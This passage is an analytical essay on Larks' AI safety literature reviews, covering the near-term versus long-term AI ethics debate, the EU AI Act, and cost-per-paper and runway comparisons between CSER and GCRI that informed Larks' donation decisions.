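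The fourth paper was a response by Haydn Belfield and colleagues, again from both centres, to a European Commission consultation on AI. They recommended strict rules, mostly on near-term issues. Larks noticed no explicit mention of catastrophic risk, but thought that some of the rules could be beneficial in the long run and that the style would appeal to policymakers. Larks also wondered whether Belfield and his colleagues secretly hoped to slow AI progress by making it arduous to deploy AI in Europe, but noted that they denied this.

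Larks never settled whether such a motive would be good or bad. If the rules slowed dangerous AI, the response would be relevant to existential risk. But it would also be using near-term concerns to pursue a long-term aim, which Larks called disingenuous. As with Whittlestone and Clark's paper on monitoring AI, the work's relevance to Larks' readers depended partly on a motive the researchers had not stated.

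### The change in 2021

In 2020 Larks called it "a bad idea" to use near-term issues to introduce people to existential risk. In 2021 Larks dropped those words and acknowledged that near-term work could also lead to governance institutions that would do useful work later, but still found the approach somewhat disingenuous and added that it might attract "grifters". Larks also added a subheading that presented the matter as a choice between building capacity and tolerating poor reasoning.

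The same review offered a test case in the EU's proposed law on AI, which concentrated on sensitive uses such as biometrics and the vetting of individuals. As Larks read it, a general system was exempt unless someone put it to one of those uses. Much of DeepMind's work would fall outside the law for three separate reasons: Britain had left the EU, many of the company's systems were not on the market, and the law did not cover AGI. Larks acknowledged that the institutions set up under the law could in theory regulate AGI one day, but noted that the EU often fails to amend its rules even when they are clearly deficient.

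Larks was too pessimistic about this law, which began with near-term uses but came to cover some of the dangers Larks cared about most. The version the EU adopted in 2024 separately requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A new AI Office within the Commission supervises these companies. They can help show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in 2025, that includes loss of control over AI among the risks they must consider.

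This is good evidence for the concession Larks made in 2021. But legislators added the new duties before the law passed, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI a public issue, so the episode doesn't show that the EU readily updates laws already in force. Nor does it show that the Cambridge researchers' submissions were decisive. Nobody knows yet how much the duties reduce existential risk.

### Replies from Cambridge

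Staff of the two centres do not seem to have challenged Larks on near-term ethics in the comments, where they mostly discussed CSER's output. In 2020 one reader quoted the opening of the paper on ethical principles for engineers, which mentions more than 70 published sets of principles for AI, and asked whether the review would be more complete if it covered such work. That number could also support Larks, since a field that has produced so many sets of principles does not obviously need more people writing them.

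In a 2019 paper, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps is a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected. For example, methods for making today's systems reliable and understandable, and the rules governments write for those systems, may carry over to more powerful ones. Larks later wrote that the paper was better understood as a "speech act", roughly an attempt to bring people together more than a claim about the world.

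That answer is too quick, because Larks accepted the same connection in technical research, where one reason to make current systems safer is that AGI may develop from them. If methods can carry over, institutions and laws may too, as the European case suggests. Larks could reply that bad laws carry over just as easily, which is a good reason to assess each proposal separately.

Carina Prunkl of FHI and Whittlestone, then at CFI, proposed replacing the division between near-term and long-term issues with a description of each issue's impacts, the capabilities of the AI involved, and how certain and how large the problem is. Discrimination by today's algorithms, for instance, might increase inequality for generations, which makes it hard to call either near-term or long-term.

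Larks was not convinced by the new scheme. The purpose of grouping things is to summarise, and Larks had yet to see a confusion that the scheme would clear up. Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had misread the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Larks pointed out that Etzioni would have been closer to the truth if he had relied on the usual stereotype of the long-term camp. Larks also thought everyone would put discrimination and inequality in the short-term camp.

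Larks is right about Etzioni, but the last reply supports Prunkl and Whittlestone, because in it Larks classifies the issue by who worries about it, when the question was how long the harm would last. Larks' own tags have the same problem. Larks tagged Whittlestone and Ovadya's paper "Strategy" despite its near-term focus, but tagged the paper on inattentive supervisors "NearAI". By 2021 the list of tags included both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm", with no explanation of the difference. Two labels may be enough to describe the camps, but they are a poor guide to which papers a donor should care about.

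Matthijs Maas and Charlotte Stix made the most practical proposal, in 2021. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. For instance, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about AGI might both support independent audits of AI companies. Maas and Stix added that public quarrels make both camps look less credible and strengthen those who see AI as a race. Larks summarised their argument without objecting, and noted that others had made similar arguments.

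Their proposal avoids several of Larks' objections. It doesn't require anyone to believe, or pretend to believe, that bias is a grave problem. But it doesn't make a harmful policy less harmful, and it offers little help when the two camps want different things from the same regulator.

Larks had been more dismissive of an earlier proposal by Baum that everyone worried about AI, in the near or the long term, should unite against those who are not. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, published in December 2017, Larks couldn't see why anyone would agree to this. Larks argued that people with long-term worries spent little time attacking near-term ones, and that persuading people with near-term worries to stop criticising long-term ones would be about as hard as converting them. The first point no longer held a year later, when Larks' own review had sections arguing against worries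 about cars, unemployment and bias.

### Whether the two concerns compete

In speculating about "greenwashing", Larks assumes that attention to near-term harms can distract from existential risk. Many critics of existential risk research make the opposite complaint, that it distracts from near-term harms, and Cave and Dihal's warning about misdirected concern is similar.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested the critics' version. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

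This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern to divide between existential risk and near-term harms. It is only indirect evidence about Larks' speculation, because the main finding is about how reading about existential risk affects concern for near-term harms, rather than the reverse. Reading a headline is also very different from hearing an executive answer a question about extinction by talking about privacy. People's strong concern about immediate harms does suggest that near-term issues are a reasonable way to get the public's attention. However, Larks was mainly worried about putting off AI researchers, and the experiments did not examine them separately.

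The experiments also don't measure competition for money and researchers' time. A grant spent on a study of robots in films can't also fund a study of how to control AGI, even if readers are willing to worry about both.

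## From research output to a view on funding

Larks did not choose CSER or CFI for a donation in any of the six reviews. CSER came closest in 2020, when Larks planned to support BERI, which helps CSER among other groups. In the earlier years, Larks passed over CSER mainly because a smaller rival published about as much for far less money. By 2019 that cost advantage had nearly disappeared, and Larks gave a different reason for not choosing CSER.

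### What CSER spent

The 2016 review has no budget figure for CSER. In 2017 Larks put CSER's annual budget at about £750,000, guessed that a bit less than half went on AI risk, and reported that CSER would have to raise more money to continue after its grants ran out in 2019. In 2018 Larks estimated from "very rough numbers" that CSER had a budget of about $1 million and 1.25 years of reserves.

The figures are more exact from 2019. CSER had spent £789,000 in 2017-18 and £801,000 in 2018-19, and planned to spend £1.1 million in 2019-20 and £880,000 in 2020-21. It spent £854,000 in 2019-20, over a fifth less than planned. By the 2020 review it was planning to spend £1.2 million in the coming year.

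The 2021 review puts CSER's costs at $854,000 for one year and $1.3 million for the next. The first number exactly matches the earlier figure in pounds, so the dollar sign is probably a mistake. A reader who took it at face value would underestimate CSER's costs by more than a quarter.

### What each piece of research cost

Larks weighed output against budget by judgement and never published a cost per paper. The comparison Larks cared about most was between CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), because both study several existential risks and mostly write about strategy. We can check that comparison by dividing each organisation's spending in a year by the number of its works Larks summarised, though this is cruder than anything in the reviews.

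| Review | CSER | GCRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £750,000 / 3 works = £250,000 | $117,000 / 6 works = $19,500 |
| 2018 | $1 million / 8 works = $125,000 | $140,000 / 9 works = $15,600 |
| 2019 | £801,000 / 11 works = £73,000 | $250,000 / 3 works = $83,000 |
| 2020 | £854,000 / 10 works = £85,000 | $300,000 / 4 works = $75,000 |

In 2018 a CSER work cost about eight times as much as a GCRI one. In 2019, with pounds converted to dollars, it cost only about 10% more, and in 2020 a little under 50% more. For 2021, 1.3 million over five works comes to 260,000 each, three times the 2020 figure.

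CSER's apparent cost per work tripled in a year because Larks had largely stopped counting its work on other risks, while the budget still included that work. Counting only the AI share of the budget doesn't reliably correct for this. If that share was still a bit less than half in 2019-20, about £400,000 paid for six works on AI, or some £67,000 each. But the same correction for 2018 gives nearly $500,000 for a single work on AI, the modification of *Civilization V*, which must have cost far less.

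The count has other faults. Adding the fourteen publications that Larks missed in 2018 would cut that year's cost per publication from $125,000 to about $45,000. Larks lists joint papers under the first author's organisation, so CSER paid for part of the work on several papers listed under FHI. Papers also tend to come out a year or more after the work is done, which makes a growing centre look more expensive than it is.

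Papers also differ greatly in value, but a simple count gives the study of competition law that Larks called excellent the same weight as a reply to a critic. GCRI's record shows how this can mislead a donor. Adam Gleave won a 2017 donor lottery, in which people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. Gleave gave some of it to GCRI and recommended that it put quality ahead of quantity. When its output fell in 2019, GCRI cited a focus on quality and unlucky timing. Its cost per work had risen fivefold, and part of that rise may have come from following Gleave's recommendation.

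### Runway and the value of the next donation

Larks used runway, the time an organisation can operate on the money it has or has been promised, as a rough measure of how urgently it needed funding. In 2018 Larks thought a year's runway was plenty. A commenter objected that a charity with one fundraising drive a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, and suggested 18 months. Larks first replied that donors could still rescue such a charity the following December, then conceded that this left the rescue to other donors, and in 2019 used a threshold of about 18 months. CSER's runway of 1.25 years was long enough under the first threshold but slightly too short under the second.

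By 2019 Larks doubted that runway meant much for CSER. The centre relied on several grants with different end dates. It told Larks that its runway would start to decline in early 2021 and that all its current grants would end by mid-2024. A single runway figure can mislead when funding is split up like this. Suppose a centre spends £1 million a year and has £3 million in promised grants, which looks like three years of runway. If £2 million of that is for a study of biological risks, an AI researcher whose own grant ends next summer could still lose their job.

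Budget plans also change. £2 million would have lasted CSER 2.3 years on the £880,000 budget it first planned for 2020-21, but only 1.7 years on its later plan of £1.2 million.

Larks made the same point about runway for the Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy centre at Oxford, which had to raise the money for a researcher's full four- or five-year contract before hiring them. In 2018 Larks counted this rule against both the institute and FHI because it raised the effective cost of funding research there. Larks did not say whether Cambridge had a similar rule. If it did, a small donation to CSER could have gone unused until others had given enough to fund a whole post.

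A more basic difficulty, which Larks acknowledged from the start, is that dividing output by budget gives an average, while a donor needs to know what marginal funding would achieve. With CSER's director and administrators already paid for, one more researcher might have produced papers for much less than £85,000 each. Or the same money might have gone on a workshop and produced no papers.

GCRI is again the best example. Its spending rose by $110,000 between 2018 and 2019, enough to pay for about seven more works at its 2018 average cost. Instead, the number Larks summarised fell from nine to three. Larks had warned in 2018 that small organisations often become less productive as they grow, and in 2016 had preferred to fund groups that were either very small or fairly large. CSER was neither for much of this period, as it grew from one part-time employee into a centre with a budget of over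 £1 million.

One way to estimate the value of marginal funding is to look at what the newest staff have done, since new money mostly pays for new people. Open Philanthropy took this approach when it evaluated MIRI. Larks thought it was probably a mistake, because an organisation can hire productive newcomers to cover up a decline among its longer-serving staff. The choice of method matters a lot for CSER, because two researchers hired in 2020, Whittlestone and Maas, were behind most of the work Larks summarised in 2021. By then, a donor who looked only at recent hires would have been much more confident that CSER was a strong AI group than one who looked at its whole record.

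### Where Larks gave

In 2016 Larks decided to give the most to MIRI, somewhat less to FHI and a smaller amount to GCRI, and hid the decision in rot13. CSER had not yet published anything for Larks to judge. In 2017 Larks chose MIRI and GCRI, with a much smaller gift to AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive.

In 2017, Larks gave the reasoning uncoded, calling GCRI's productivity "especially noteworthy" because its budget was an order of magnitude smaller than CSER's. The actual ratio was a little over eight to one, so this was roughly right. The coded text of 2018 made the comparison more directly. Larks thought GCRI looked "significantly better" than CSER because it had spent far less and had not clearly produced less in total. The table above supports that judgement for both years, and even adding the fourteen missing papers would not reverse it.

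GCRI therefore got another donation in 2018. So did the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Larks also planned to reward individual researchers for useful work they had already done. MIRI got nothing, because it had stopped publishing most of its research.

Larks was harshest in 2019, writing that CSER's research was "just not focused enough to warrant donations for AI Risk work". Larks donated to CHAI and GCRI again that year, and also to Ought, which tests ways of breaking hard questions into easier ones, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to many small projects. GCRI's output had dropped, but Larks gave to it in case this was only bad timing.

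It is hard to see why a lack of focus ruled out CSER but not GCRI. One of GCRI's three works that year was mainly about AI, compared with three of CSER's eleven, which is almost the same share. GCRI was still cheaper per work on AI, at $250,000 compared with roughly $340,000, but one more AI paper from CSER would have nearly closed the gap.

Larks had better reasons for preferring GCRI. It had produced a lot of research cheaply for several years, so one bad year was easier to forgive. The same donation also made more difference there. In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, set up with money from CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $60,000 to GCRI and $40,000 to CSER. The grants equalled about a quarter of GCRI's annual spending but only about 4% of CSER's.

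In 2020 Larks admitted he had been "quite harsh on CSER" and found its productivity and focus significantly improved. The papers clearly show the improvement in focus, but the gain in productivity is less obvious, since Larks summarised one work fewer than the year before and CSER had spent slightly more. However, the number of works on AI doubled from three to six, and CSER's total spending per AI work nearly halved, from £267,000 to £142,000. That is a real gain for a donor interested in AI, even if some of it reflects what Larks chose to read.

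Even so, Larks expected to give to BERI instead, and noted that this would support CSER indirectly. BERI can, for instance, hire an engineer or an assistant for a research group that would struggle to do so through its university. That could make a small donation more useful than the same sum paid into a centre's general budget. Larks had not been able to recommend this route before. In 2018 Larks withdrew BERI's entry and any suggestion of donating to it, and in 2019 BERI said it wasn't seeking money from the public.

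Supporting CSER through BERI has two drawbacks. BERI also helps groups such as FHI and CHAI, so only part of a donation would benefit CSER. And BERI is hard to judge by Larks' usual method of reading papers. Larks noted in 2019 that authors tended not to mention BERI's support on the front page, and that the review had probably missed some of the papers BERI helped with.

In 2021 Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, with BERI as the probable second choice. Larks had been sceptical of the fund, but changed position in 2019 after new managers began backing projects that ordinary donors could not have found. Larks still complained that over a quarter of the fund's money went to large organisations, calling this a mild "tax" on donors who could evaluate those organisations themselves. On that reasoning, the choice of the fund is only weak evidence of Larks' opinion of CSER, since anyone could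 look up CSER and donate to it directly.

The choice is also harder to trust than earlier ones. In 2019 Larks handled conflicts of interest by not assessing the two funders concerned, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By 2021 there were so many conflicts that doing the same would have left little to review. Larks' blanket warning was honest, but readers couldn't tell from it whether Larks had ties to the fund, BERI or CSER, or in which direction any ties might bias the choice. They could still check Larks' comments on a paper by reading the paper, but they had no similar way to check the donation decision.

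CFI was never a serious candidate. The 2019 decision did not mention it, although that was the year of its first entry.

### Replies about funding and effects on donors

In the comments on the early reviews, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defended CSER's output but did not ask readers to fund it, though he did ask them to consider GCRI. In 2016 he argued that GCRI had done useful work on very little money, was badly placed to attract large funders, and had never had the chance to show what it could do with a bigger budget. His evidence included a well-received conference talk by Maas, then a GCRI research associate, whom CSER hired four years later.

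Ó hÉigeartaigh repeated the appeal more strongly in 2017, warning that GCRI's team could plan only a short way ahead. This was generous, because CSER itself then needed to replace its grants within two years. His argument was about marginal funding, and it led to the same choice Larks had made by comparing averages.

There is little evidence that the reviews moved money towards or away from Cambridge. Giving Compass, a website for donors, reprinted part of the 2017 conclusion, including Larks' comparison of GCRI's and CSER's budgets. The reprint showed an unfavourable comparison to people who may never have visited the forum, but it isn't evidence that any of them acted on it. One reader said the 2020 review made them lean further towards the Long-Term Future Fund, and another had used it to assess several organisations quickly during a donation-matching campaign. Neither mentioned CSER or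 CFI.
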